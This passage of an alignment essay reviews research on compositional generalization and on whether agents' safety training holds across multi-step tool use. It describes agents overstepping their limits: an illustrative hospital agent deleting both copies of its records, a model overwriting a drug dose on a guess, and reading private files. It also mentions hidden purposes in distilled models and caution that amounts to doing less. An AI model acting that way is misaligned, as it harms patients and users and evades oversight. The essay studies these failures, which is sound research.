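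Yudkowsky raises a separate problem with the distillation step, which he calls "X-and-only-X". Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as secretly sending signals to mobile phones. A perfect copy of a trustworthy team would have no such hidden purpose, but an imperfect one might. Christiano, who did not expect perfect copies, wanted a more capable system to oversee each new assistant, with access to its reasoning. He also wanted other methods to find the situations in which the assistant was most likely to fail.

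In 2018, Christiano hoped to see good demonstrations that people could divide hard problems in this way within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, Christiano said the demonstrations had not arrived and progress had been much slower than he had hoped. His team was then working on physics problems, which he considered easier than inventing Hessian-free optimization but hard for basically the same reasons.

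After the language model GPT-3 appeared, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about imitation. Christiano thought it now looked likely that imperfect imitations of people would do useful work and broadly share people's sense of what they ought to do. He expected this to remain true when many imitations worked together, though he said it was not yet clear. Soares still doubted that harmless reasoners could solve hard problems together without the whole system becoming dangerous, and he thought there was little evidence either way.

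## What lets a neural network handle combinations it has never seen?

To judge a plan as a whole, a model has to work out what the plan's steps will do together, usually without having seen that combination before. Researchers have studied this ability, called compositional generalization, mostly in small networks and on artificial tasks. None of the experiments in this section trained a network to judge right and wrong. But a network also learns value judgements from examples and applies them to new combinations, so the same conditions for success probably apply.

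### A short history, 1988 to 2023

The debate goes back to *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people think. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts in a different order. A network that only learns associations might manage one sentence and not the other. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the new ones right. But when the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, along with every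 kind of command for walking, running and looking, none got more than 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that follow-up studies tried other divisions of the data and other kinds of network, but still found that the networks had not fully mastered the rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. They gave a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, a long series of small tasks. Words changed meaning from task to task, so the network had to practise working out a new word from a few examples and combining it with others. It got 0.22 per cent of the "jump" test wrong, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same type of network after ordinary training. On a similar test with an invented language, it did about as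 well as people, who got 81 per cent right. But it failed every time on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than it had seen, and on certain new sentence structures in another test. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks.

### Tasks built from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether ordinary networks could learn to compose without such designed practice. They built large families of tasks by combining $K$ out of $M$ modules, each of which is a grid of numbers. To make a task, they add up the grids of the chosen modules, each scaled by its own amount, and use the total as the connection weights of a small neural network. The network under test receives an input and a description of the task, and must match the small network's output. They train it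 on some of the tasks and test it on the rest.

They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average answer. With 16 modules combined three at a time, large enough networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on tasks they had never seen. This held for all six ways of describing a task, including a list of the modules, an English sentence and a handful of worked examples.

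Scores rose with both the number of different training tasks and the size of the network. The effect of size is more surprising, because a bigger network has more room to memorize its training tasks without learning how they are built. The number of training tasks needed for a score of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the networks needed to train on a smaller share of the possible tasks as the total grew.

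Redhardt and colleagues think this happens because the general solution is so much simpler. A network that memorized every task would need a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. They proved that a network can instead come within an error of $\varepsilon$ on every task with a number of neurons on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}+M.$$

Doubling the number of modules therefore at most roughly doubles the number of neurons needed. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. The experiments suggest that training often does find one, at least on synthetic data.

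### What the training tasks must include

Scaling failed when the training tasks left out a module, because the network could not learn it. The network also did noticeably worse when a few modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few appeared much more often than the others. If learned values behave similarly, they will be least reliable for rare steps, which probably include many of the dangerous ones.

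Training also has to connect the modules. If the modules in one group only appear with each other, the network can't learn how they combine with the rest. Suppose, for example, that the value of a two-part task is one number for its first part plus another for its second, and that parts from group A never occur with parts from group B. We can add 5 to the number for every first part in group A and subtract 5 from the number for every second part in group A. Every training example keeps the same total, but the prediction for a task that starts with a part from A and ends with one from B rises by 5. We can't determine which prediction is right from the training data, even with more examples of the same kind.

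Developers could create a gap like this by accident if they taught a model its values in conversation and its practical skills in separate tasks with tools. Claude 4's chat-based harmlessness training looks a little like this, but the gap can't have been complete, because better chat transcripts improved the model's behaviour with tools. Ordinary pretraining text also discusses actions and their ethics together, which probably provides some of the missing connections.

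### Reading the parts from inside the network

Redhardt and colleagues also looked at what the successful networks had in common. They trained a linear decoder, which takes weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to identify the modules in a task and the strength of each. On unseen tasks built from three of 16 modules, the decoder scored between 0.90 and 0.99.

A linear decoder could identify a task's modules from the network's activations even when the task description did not make them easy to read. When worked examples described the task, the decoder scored 0.90 using the activations but −0.23 using only the description, which is worse than guessing the average. The network had apparently separated the modules itself. Across networks with different amounts of training data, the decoder's score on the activations accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in how well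 they handled new tasks.

They found a weaker version of the same pattern in four image generators, which had to draw scenes such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. The generators tended to succeed at the kinds of scene whose parts a decoder could read from their activations, and how readable the parts were accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success. These are correlations, so they don't show that separating the parts causes success. Separating the parts in the input is also not enough to ensure success. Some networks received a plain list of the modules but lost that information in their deeper layers and failed on new tasks.

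### When more images don't help

A second study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image-recognition networks on pictures that varied in two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. Each property had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in training with only $k$ values of the other property. The networks then had to name both properties in pictures of the combinations left out of training.

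Each property had three values, and each value appeared in two training combinations, so training included six of the nine possible combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy dropped by between 27 and 95 per cent on the other three. For handwritten digits in different colours, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by between 3 and 17 per cent. The test also favoured the networks, because the researchers picked the version of each network that did best on the test pictures.

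They then tried giving the networks up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent. Adding different combinations helped much more:

| Share of combinations in training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Features that did not identify the properties reliably, and random guesses on new combinations |
| 25% to 75% | Features that identified both properties, and 60–80% accuracy on new combinations |
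| Over 75% | A nearly additive representation, and over 90% accuracy on new combinations in most datasets |

A neural network represents a picture as a vector, a list of numbers it computes from the picture. The representation is additive if the vector for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation is exactly additive and the vectors being added are sufficiently independent of each other, two combinations for each value, such as "red" or "square", are enough to train a simple classifier that identifies all the other combinations correctly.

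This works because an additive structure lets us calculate the cases we haven't seen. If $r$ is the representation of a picture, then

$$r(\text{red circle})=r(\text{red square})+r(\text{blue circle})-r(\text{blue square}).$$

Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones determine the rest. Using each colour and each shape in two combinations gives 20. The share needed falls quickly as the number of values grows. For two properties with 1,000 values each, 2,000 combinations out of a million could be enough, as long as they connect all the values. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that this kind of structure is necessary for vision models to generalize this way.

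However, the networks became strongly additive only after they had seen most of the combinations. A model might need to see that many only once, in pretraining, and then learn new classifications from only a few. Uselis and colleagues tested this on large pretrained vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best model identified at least one of the properties with over 90 per cent accuracy, but no model was close to perfect on all of them. Pretraining seems to provide some additive structure, but not enough to rely on.

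### Two meanings of "more data"

Both studies found that adding new combinations to the training data helps, and they disagree less than their titles suggest because they added different kinds of data. Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations of modules, while Uselis and colleagues had little success adding more pictures of combinations the network had already seen.

The experiment with extra pictures also used an especially difficult setting, with three values per property and each value appearing in only one combination. If every square is red, every circle is blue and every triangle is green, a network can name the shapes from colour alone, and more pictures of the same combinations would not correct this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also did poorly with two combinations per value, when colour no longer determined the shape.

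The studies also seem to disagree about how much coverage a network needs, perhaps because the same percentage can give a network very different amounts of experience with each part. The image networks did best when trained on over 75 per cent of the combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues sometimes held out 99 per cent or more of their tasks. In a grid of ten colours and ten shapes, 10 per cent coverage means that each colour appears with about one shape. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, so 10 per cent coverage there means 56 combinations, with each module in about ten of them. As the number of possible combinations grows, a smaller share of them can show each part alongside enough different parts.

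Earlier results with SCAN fit this explanation. When trained on a random 1 per cent of the commands, about 210, the network got only about 5 per cent of new commands right, but when trained on 4 per cent it got about 93 per cent right. At 4 per cent, most of the pieces of the new commands had appeared in training. The "jump" test had far more training commands, but hardly any information about how "jump" combines with other words. When Lake and Baroni added eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training set, accuracy on new "jump" commands rose to 38.3 per cent. With 32, it reached 88.4 per cent.

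The experiments still differ in that the networks in the module experiments received a description specifying the task's parts, while the image networks had to discover from the pixels which features counted as colour and which as shape. It is also hard to say how either result applies to a model trained on the internet. Uselis and colleagues point out that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Redhardt and colleagues say nobody yet knows which training distributions are good enough for real data, because nobody knows the process that generated the data.

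This is fairly good news for the optimist, whose first requirement is that a model can compose its skills. A standard network can learn to handle new combinations if its training connects the parts and shows each one in enough different settings.

### What an additive judge would miss

Suppose a model learns values in the same way, by learning a number for each step and adding up the numbers to judge a new combination. With 1,000 kinds of step, developers could give it feedback on about 2,000 well-chosen pairs, and it could then judge all million possible pairs. Optimists about learned values hope for something like this.

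The hospital's two deletions are the smallest possible example. Suppose training has covered three of the four cases: no deletion (0), only the local copy (+10) and only the remote copy (+10). An additive judge therefore predicts that deleting both is worth

$$10+10-0=+20.$$

The true value is −980, so the judge's estimate of +20 is off by 1,000, the size of the interaction. If losing the records counted as −1,000,000, the error would be 1,000,000. More examples of the three familiar cases would only reinforce the estimate of +20.

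An additive judge generalizes from so few examples because it treats each part as contributing the same amount in every combination. Emergent harm arises when a part's contribution changes with the combination, so for the same reason the judge will always miss it in combinations it hasn't seen.

Real networks can be much more flexible than this, but the way they learn can push them towards the same answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which are simpler than most neural networks but approximate some of them well. A kernel model judges a new case by its similarity to the training examples. They assumed that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many parts they share. For a pair of parts $z_1$ and $z_2$ that appeared together in training, the model's output has the form

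$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2).$$

The last term lets the model fit any training data, including a disaster that occurs only when both parts are present. But if a pair never appeared in training, the last term is missing and the model can only add the other two. So a model that can represent interactions can still predict none for a new pair.

The total isn't always as high as +20. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that these models partly memorize each training example as a special case, and whatever they store that way is no help with new ones. They call this a memorization leak. For the hospital, let $s$ measure how strongly the model represents each choice separately, where 0.5 means that it does not represent the pair of choices at all. If cases with nothing in common have a similarity of zero, the model's prediction for deleting both copies works out as

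$$\frac{20s}{1-2s^2}.$$

This is +20 when $s=0.5$ and about +12 when $s=0.4$. It approaches 0 as $s$ does, but is never negative. The leak weakens the model's preference for destroying the records, but gives it no reason to refuse.

The theory gives more reason for optimism about longer plans. If a plan has three parts and two of them appeared together in training, the model can account for the interaction between those two even though the whole plan is new. A model that has learned how bad it is to delete both copies could therefore give a low value to many longer plans that include the same two deletions. This matters because training covers pairs of steps much better than larger groups, as the count of combinations showed. But the feedback on the pair has to reflect the loss, and the model may still miss a harm that needs four or five steps together.

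Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their predictions on several kinds of image network, which are not kernel models. In one task, the networks had to add the hidden values of two images. On new pairs, their answers were too close to zero, as the theory predicted. In another task, a context signal showed which of two features determined the right answer. When the researchers left a large set of combinations out of training, the context alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training cases, and the networks did worse than chance on the left-out combinations. Similarly, if nearly every deletion an agent saw during "clean up the server" tasks was fine, it might learn to approve deletions whenever the task is a clean-up, without checking what it is deleting.

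However, a sum of this kind can solve the tasks given to the image networks, so the experiments don't show that networks would still use sums where sums give the wrong answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, and they say that other ways of learning could avoid the limits they found.

### How a network can represent the interaction

An additive representation doesn't force a model to make additive judgements. As before, let $a$ be 1 if the agent deletes the local copy and $b$ be 1 if it deletes the remote copy, and suppose that anyone can read both numbers from the network's activations. A judge that only takes a weighted sum of them will be additive. But a single extra neuron can compute

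$$h=\max(0,\;a+b-1),$$

which is 1 if the agent deletes both copies and 0 otherwise. The judgement $10a+10b-1000h$ is then correct in all four cases. Additive representations actually make this easier, because the neuron has the two facts it needs in a convenient form.

Learning to multiply $h$ by −1,000 is harder. In all three training cases $h$ is 0, so weights of −1,000, 0 and +1,000 all fit perfectly. The network has to learn the right weight from something else, such as an example in which both copies disappear, or general knowledge about what happens to people who lose their only copy of something.

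The module experiments show that networks can learn how modules interact and apply this to new combinations. The small networks that define the tasks add up their modules' contributions to each neuron, then turn any negative total into zero. If one module contributes −3 to a neuron and another contributes +2, their separate outputs are 0 and 2, which add up to 2. But the combined total is −1, so the correct output is 0. A network that added up the separate outputs would get many such cases wrong, yet the networks that Redhardt and colleagues trained scored close to 1 on new combinations.

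They could do this because every combination in those experiments follows the same rule, so each training task provides evidence about all the others. Some harms also follow a shared rule. An agent might learn from lost photographs and contracts that having no copies left of something valuable is bad. The number of copies left is $2-a-b$, which a network can easily compute for hospital records too. Deleting both copies of the records would then be a new combination with a familiar bad result.

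Even this lesson contains an interaction, because losing the last copy of a temporary file doesn't matter. If training included many useless files and few valuable ones, an additive judge could learn that losing a last copy is only slightly bad on average, and so rate the saving as greater than the harm. A harm that depends on an unusual fact, such as a law that applies to one kind of record, may not follow any rule that appeared elsewhere in training.

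## Do language models combine skills they learned separately?

An agent that judges whole plans has to combine what it knows about the separate steps. Small networks can learn to handle new combinations if their training connects the parts. Several research groups have looked for the same ability in language models by teaching a model some skills one at a time, then giving it problems that need more than one. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One group reports that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine its skills, another reports that it mostly doesn't, and a third reports that it does only if earlier training already contained some combinations.

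All of these groups used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an automatic check scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. Because the groups share this method, it can't explain the conflict. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in which problems the groups rewarded their models for solving.

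### Practice on single skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters. One puts a mark on each side of every letter, and another removes any letter that repeats the one before it. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did. The researchers showed it the code for each function and had it work out some outputs. They then trained it on its correct solutions with the code removed, so that it had to remember what each function did.

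In the next stage, the model practised with some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. When they rewarded it only on single-function problems, it learned to solve about 90 per cent of them. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about $0.9^2=81$ per cent of problems that feed the output of one function into another. It solved fewer than 25 per cent of these, and almost none with three functions. In more than half of its answers to three-function problems, it ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function, and in over a third it misread how the functions fitted together.

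Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with mathematics in *OMEGA*. For each pair of skills, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on problems that needed one skill or the other, but never both. The training greatly improved the separate skills, but for almost every pair the model still failed on problems that required combining them.

One of their examples shows why this is hard. The training problems ask for the highest common factor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factorize as

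$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^3-1)(x^2+1),$$

$$x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2-4)(x^2+1).$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots. A model can therefore use both skills correctly and still get the wrong answer. If it lists each polynomial's real roots and compares them, it will find 1 for the first and ±2 for the second, and conclude that the polynomials have no common factor.

The third experiment used data structures, which are ways for a program to organize information. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded one copy of Qwen3-4B for single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because counting starts from 0. A composed task might then require the model to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

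The benefit of single-operation training shrank as the composed tasks became more complicated. This training helped slightly when a task repeated one kind of operation, and hardly at all when insertions alternated with deletions. The last type of task split into branches whose results the model had to merge. All the models were nearly perfect at the single operations in this type of task, but the model trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the composed tasks got longer.

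In all three results, models that practised skills separately did not reliably learn to combine them, even when they were very good at each skill.

### Practice on combinations

Yuan and colleagues got much better results when they rewarded the model for solving two-function problems instead. They also tried fine-tuning it on correct worked solutions to the same problems.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
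|---|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning, two-function solutions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The last model also solved about 15 per cent of problems with four functions. In the three-function problems the researchers examined, it never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes came from misapplying a single function. It had not practised combining the functions in the test, so it had learned something about combining functions in general.

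Fine-tuning did badly here even though its examples were correct, perhaps because it only imitates good solutions, while reinforcement learning also discourages the model's own bad ones. In a study by He and colleagues, the difference was milder. Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions worked well for tasks as long as those in training, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. It fell less with reinforcement learning.

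The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player reaches a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. Yuan and colleagues taught some models the basics of Countdown, but gave them reinforcement learning only on strings. A model with no reinforcement learning solved about 17 per cent of the three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and training that included combinations raised it to 35 per cent. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

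This is encouraging for optimists, whose view depends on a model's learning in one field helping it in another. But practice at combining skills did not help without the individual skills.

### From wholes to parts

He and colleagues trained another copy of their model on composed tasks. It did much better on those tasks than the copy trained on single operations, and about as well on single operations. The model therefore learned single operations from composed tasks, but not the reverse. The same asymmetry appeared with two other models when insertions alternated with deletions.

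Both copies had the same number of training steps, but a composed task contains several operations, so the second copy may have had more practice. That difference in practice can't explain the results on the branching tasks, because more practice at single operations would hardly have helped a model that was already nearly perfect at them.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails. Let $\varepsilon$ be its error rate on single operations, averaged over the situations in its training. Let $q(c)$ be how often a situation $c$ occurs in that training, and $\mu_t(c)$ how often it occurs at step $t$ of a composed task if the model has made no mistakes so far. For a task of $T$ steps,

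$$\Pr(\text{failure})\leq C_T\,\varepsilon,\qquad C_T=\max_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

If the training situations match those in the composed tasks, $C_T$ is $T$, and a model with an error rate of 0.001 will fail at most 2 per cent of 20-step tasks. But if every composed task passes through a situation that made up only one in 1,000 training examples, $C_T$ is at least 1,000, and the bound allows the model to fail every time. A model that had learned to handle every situation except that one would fail every task. Kakade and Langford's bound contains a similar ratio.

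The branching tasks are harder still, because several operations can be ready at once. A model trained on single operations never has to handle that during training, so even perfect training accuracy doesn't guarantee that it can do these tasks.

If a mistake in the first step of a composed task always spoils the final answer, a model that usually gets the final answer right must usually get the first step right too. Errors can't build up within that step, because it is a single operation.

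He and colleagues also ran a small test in which they trained models on requests that needed either one call to a software tool or several, and found the same asymmetry. These tasks are closer to what an AI agent does, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Can reinforcement learning start from nothing?

Rewarding combinations doesn't always work either. In *Select and Improve*, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to do arithmetic with the whole numbers from 0 to 10, starting again from 0 after 10. Symbols such as e7 replaced the numbers, which made it harder for the model to rely on what it had already learned about mathematics. In some problems, it had to find the result of a few operations on a starting number, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

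The researchers then chained these problems together, so that each answer was used in the next problem, and rewarded the model for solving chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the problems separately. *Select and Improve* concludes that reinforcement learning can extend an ability to combine skills but does not create one, and notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

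One likely explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences between answers. If every answer to a problem is wrong, none of them beats the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of solving a problem and writes eight answers, the number used in *Select and Improve*. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

For $p=0.15$ this is about 73 per cent, so most problems teach the model something. For $p=0.001$ it is less than 1 per cent.

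Yuan and colleagues' model, Llama-3.1-8B, probably started from a better position. Its rewarded problems combined only two functions, while the other model had to start with chains of at least three. Llama was also over five times as large. Although the functions had meaningless names, its problems used ordinary nested notation like f(g(x)), which is so common in computer code that the pretraining data surely included a great deal of it. In the string experiment, reinforcement learning may therefore have developed a weak ability that the model already had, much as it did with the chains of two. To test this, someone could reward the smaller model for chains of two before moving on to longer ones.

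*Select and Improve* found another way that earlier training matters. The researchers taught some models to solve problems by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by either method at random. Each method suits one of the two kinds of problem. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only model solved 58 per cent, the backward-only model 51 per cent, and the model taught both methods 96 per cent. That model had quickly learned which method to use for which problem.

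Recognizing what a problem requires seems to be a large part of combining skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), which tests models that learn from examples in the prompt without further training, also suggests that it is important to recognize a combination and match each skill to the right step. This is easy in the string problems, where the notation shows which function comes first, but not in OMEGA's problems. OMEGA's designers chose problems that a model can't solve by using one skill after the other, so they would probably be harder than the string problems even for a model that had practised combining skills.

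### Longer problems and new structures

A problem with four functions is longer than one with two, but it has the same structure, a chain in which each output becomes the next input. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that many studies, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, confuse the ability to repeat a familiar procedure more times with the ability to combine familiar operations in a new structure without making the problem longer. The second ability is closer to what worries people about new plans.

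Park and colleagues tested the two separately, using Countdown. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers, then gave them longer ones. The smallest model solved 68 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of six-number puzzles. However, it had 32 attempts at each puzzle, and one correct answer was enough. A score of 68 per cent is compatible with an average success rate as low as 3.5 per cent per attempt, since

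$$1-(1-0.035)^{32}\approx 0.68.$$

An agent that deletes a hospital's records gets only one attempt.

To test new structures, the researchers removed the pattern $A/B+C$ from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built on it. Before training, the model sometimes used these patterns, but very rarely for the right puzzles. After training on other patterns, it learned to use them correctly, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. So reinforcement learning had taught it to do more than repeat the patterns it trained on. This is better evidence for the optimist than the longer string problems, although the new patterns were still small and used the same four operations.

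Some structures were much harder than others. For example, one way to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6 is $6\div(1-3\div4)$. The model has to write "6 ÷" before it writes the complicated expression in parentheses that makes this a good start. The table shows how often the models' answers were correct when they used each structure with division as the main operation.

| Structure | Example | Smallest model | Largest model |
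|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two equal parts | $(A+B)\div(C-D)$ | 88% | 91% |
| Complicated part first | $(A\times B-C)\div D$ | 77% | 83% |
| Complicated part last | $A\div(B-C\div D)$ | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. It did not appear when they trained a model on worked solutions, so the puzzles alone can't account for it. They also found signs of it in a much larger model that proves mathematical theorems. In its training examples, 35 per cent of the proofs that split into two parts had the harder part last. After reinforcement learning, the share was only 29 per cent in the model's own proofs of the same theorems.

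Many plans also have the harder part last, because an agent often has to act before it has worked out everything that will follow. The bottleneck was smaller in the largest model, so greater capability may help, but even that model had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

Using familiar skills in a new structure is also different from using a new skill. He et al. tested their composed-task models on problems that needed something extra, such as organizing points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure, and accuracy improved only modestly. OMEGA also included problems for which the familiar method was useless or far too slow, so the model had to find another. Training on the familiar method left accuracy near zero in most of these problems. Practice at combining familiar steps may therefore not be enough if a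 new plan needs even one new kind of step.

### Newer models, and the software around them

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to train many times under controlled conditions, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of the best current systems. Sun and colleagues also tested four of the leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without training them. Accuracy started near 100 per cent on the simplest problems in OMEGA and fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. But these models are now old, and the test made single-skill problems harder instead of requiring the models to combine skills.

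A harness, the software that controls what a model sees and lets it use tools, can lower an older model's scores and raise a newer one's. The more recent *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compared two models of similar size on eight difficult tests, most of them with very long documents. Alone, the older Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 and the newer Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5. Inside one of the harnesses, the older model's average fell to 15.3, while the newer model's rose to 46.1.

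That harness, called a Recursive Language Model, keeps long documents outside the model's own input. The model writes a program that splits the work into pieces and gives each piece to a fresh copy of the model. If this goes well, every copy gets a short, familiar problem even when the whole task is new. Zhang and colleagues trained the older model on short tasks and tested it on the same kinds of task at 2 to 64 times the length. Without a harness, it often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, its scores on the long tasks closely followed its progress on the short ones. After learning to find texts with a similar writing style, it could also use the same approach to find similar mathematics problems.

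So a system can handle new combinations that the model inside it would struggle with alone. But Zhang and colleagues also found that training on the short tasks raised the newer model's average on the eight difficult tests by only 2.4 points, because the tests called for different ways of dividing up the work. The average rose by 12.4 points, to 58.5, when they trained the model on artificial tasks that another AI model had designed to teach suitable ways of dividing it.

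They then chose 87 tasks that the improved model could solve 97.5 per cent of the time, and joined them in chains of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next. If the tasks didn't affect each other, it should have completed about $0.975^4=90$ per cent of the chains, but it completed 55.2 per cent. (The researchers chose the tasks partly because the model had done well on them, so its real success rate was probably a little lower than 97.5 per cent, but not by enough to explain the gap.) The model had been solving all four tasks in one long session. Suggesting that it pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself made its results worse, but training it to do so raised the completion rate to 77.5 per cent.

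Even a capable model can therefore become much less reliable when it does four familiar tasks in one long session, and training it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself recovered only part of the loss. The best models of 2026 may lose less, but the pattern matches the smaller experiments, where skill at each step never guaranteed success at the combined task.

### When nobody can check the answer

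These results are somewhat encouraging. With the right practice, models learn to combine skills, and they can then apply this ability to combinations and even tasks they have not practised. If values work the same way, developers should give a model feedback on whole plans as well as on single steps.

But in almost all of these experiments, a program could check the answer. A wrong combination of functions produces the wrong string, so the reward discourages it. Nobody has an equally good check for whether a plan is acceptable. If developers reward the hospital's agent only for cutting the storage bill, attempts that delete both copies will score above average, and training will strengthen them. If that lesson carries over as well as the string skills did, the agent might also start removing last copies elsewhere.

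Training on whole tasks may also teach values less reliably than it teaches skills. He et al. argue that such training teaches the parts, but they assume that a mistake in the first step always spoils the final answer. A wrong insertion does spoil the final list, but an agent could read a patient's private file to find out which records matter and then produce an excellent storage plan. A judge who sees only the plan will approve it, and the approval will reinforce the unacceptable step along with the rest.

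The software around a model could add to the problem. Dividing up a task helps because each copy of the model sees only a small and familiar piece of it. But when separate copies handle the hospital's two deletions, each deletion looks routine. The copy that wrote the program would have to notice the danger. It may have learned to divide up tasks only from problems where any division was fine if it gave the right answer.

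Some value judgements can be checked, however. Developers could build thousands of simulated hospitals, shops and archives, let an agent reorganize their files, and have a program count the surviving copies of anything important. The reward would then penalize the two deletions, and the string experiments suggest that the agent could apply what it learned to new combinations. But developers would have to think of each kind of harm in advance, or find human judges who could recognize it in a finished plan. Those judges, like the agent, would have to work out what the steps do together.

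## Does safety training hold when AI agents chain many actions?

Models can learn to combine their skills with the right practice, but that doesn't show whether they will avoid combining steps in harmful ways. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving AI agents long tasks that involve tools and recording what the agents do.

An agent can do harm in two ways. It may take a step that is unacceptable in its context, meaning one that a sensible person would reject if they knew the request, the rules and everything the agent had seen so far. The agent's values have then failed on a single step, which counts against premise 2 of the optimistic argument. Or every step may pass this test and the steps may still add up to harm, which counts against premise 3. The hospital's two deletions could be an example of either. If one agent makes both in turn, the second fails the test, but if two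 agents make one each at the same moment, both pass.

### Caution that survived more training

The most encouraging result comes from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. One language model simulates each tool's output, and another gives the finished run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day, guessed that the new dose should be 1,500 mg, and overwrote the order.

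In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) asked whether an agent that has learned to be careful stays careful when developers then train it to be helpful. He collected 3,888 runs from a range of models and paired better runs with worse ones on the same task. He then used direct preference optimization to train four small models to favour the better run in each pair. After safety training, the Qwen model asked the user to confirm a dose.

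Let $S_{\text{safe}}$ be a model's safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{help}}$ its score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ its score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that survives is

$$\frac{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}}-S_{\text{help}}}.$$

When Plaut trained models for safety first and helpfulness second, they kept an average of 84% of the safety gain, and no model kept less than 64%. When he reversed the order, about a tenth or less of the helpfulness gain survived. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, so the models applied their caution to tasks they had not practised.

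However, all four models had already received safety training from their developers, and at the start they scored only between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety according to one of the two evaluators. Plaut found a similar problem in all 19 open-weight models tested, which tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. So whatever the developers' training had taught these models about harmful requests in conversation, it had not made them careful with tools. The caution that lasted came from training on complete runs of many steps.

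Models that became safer also became less helpful across all the training methods, and a linear fit explained 77 per cent of the variation. A model could do well on both measures by looking up the missing information and then acting, as some runs in the training data did. None of the trained models learned to do this, even when Plaut rewarded safety and helpfulness together. A model that becomes safer mainly by doing less may not have learned which steps are acceptable.

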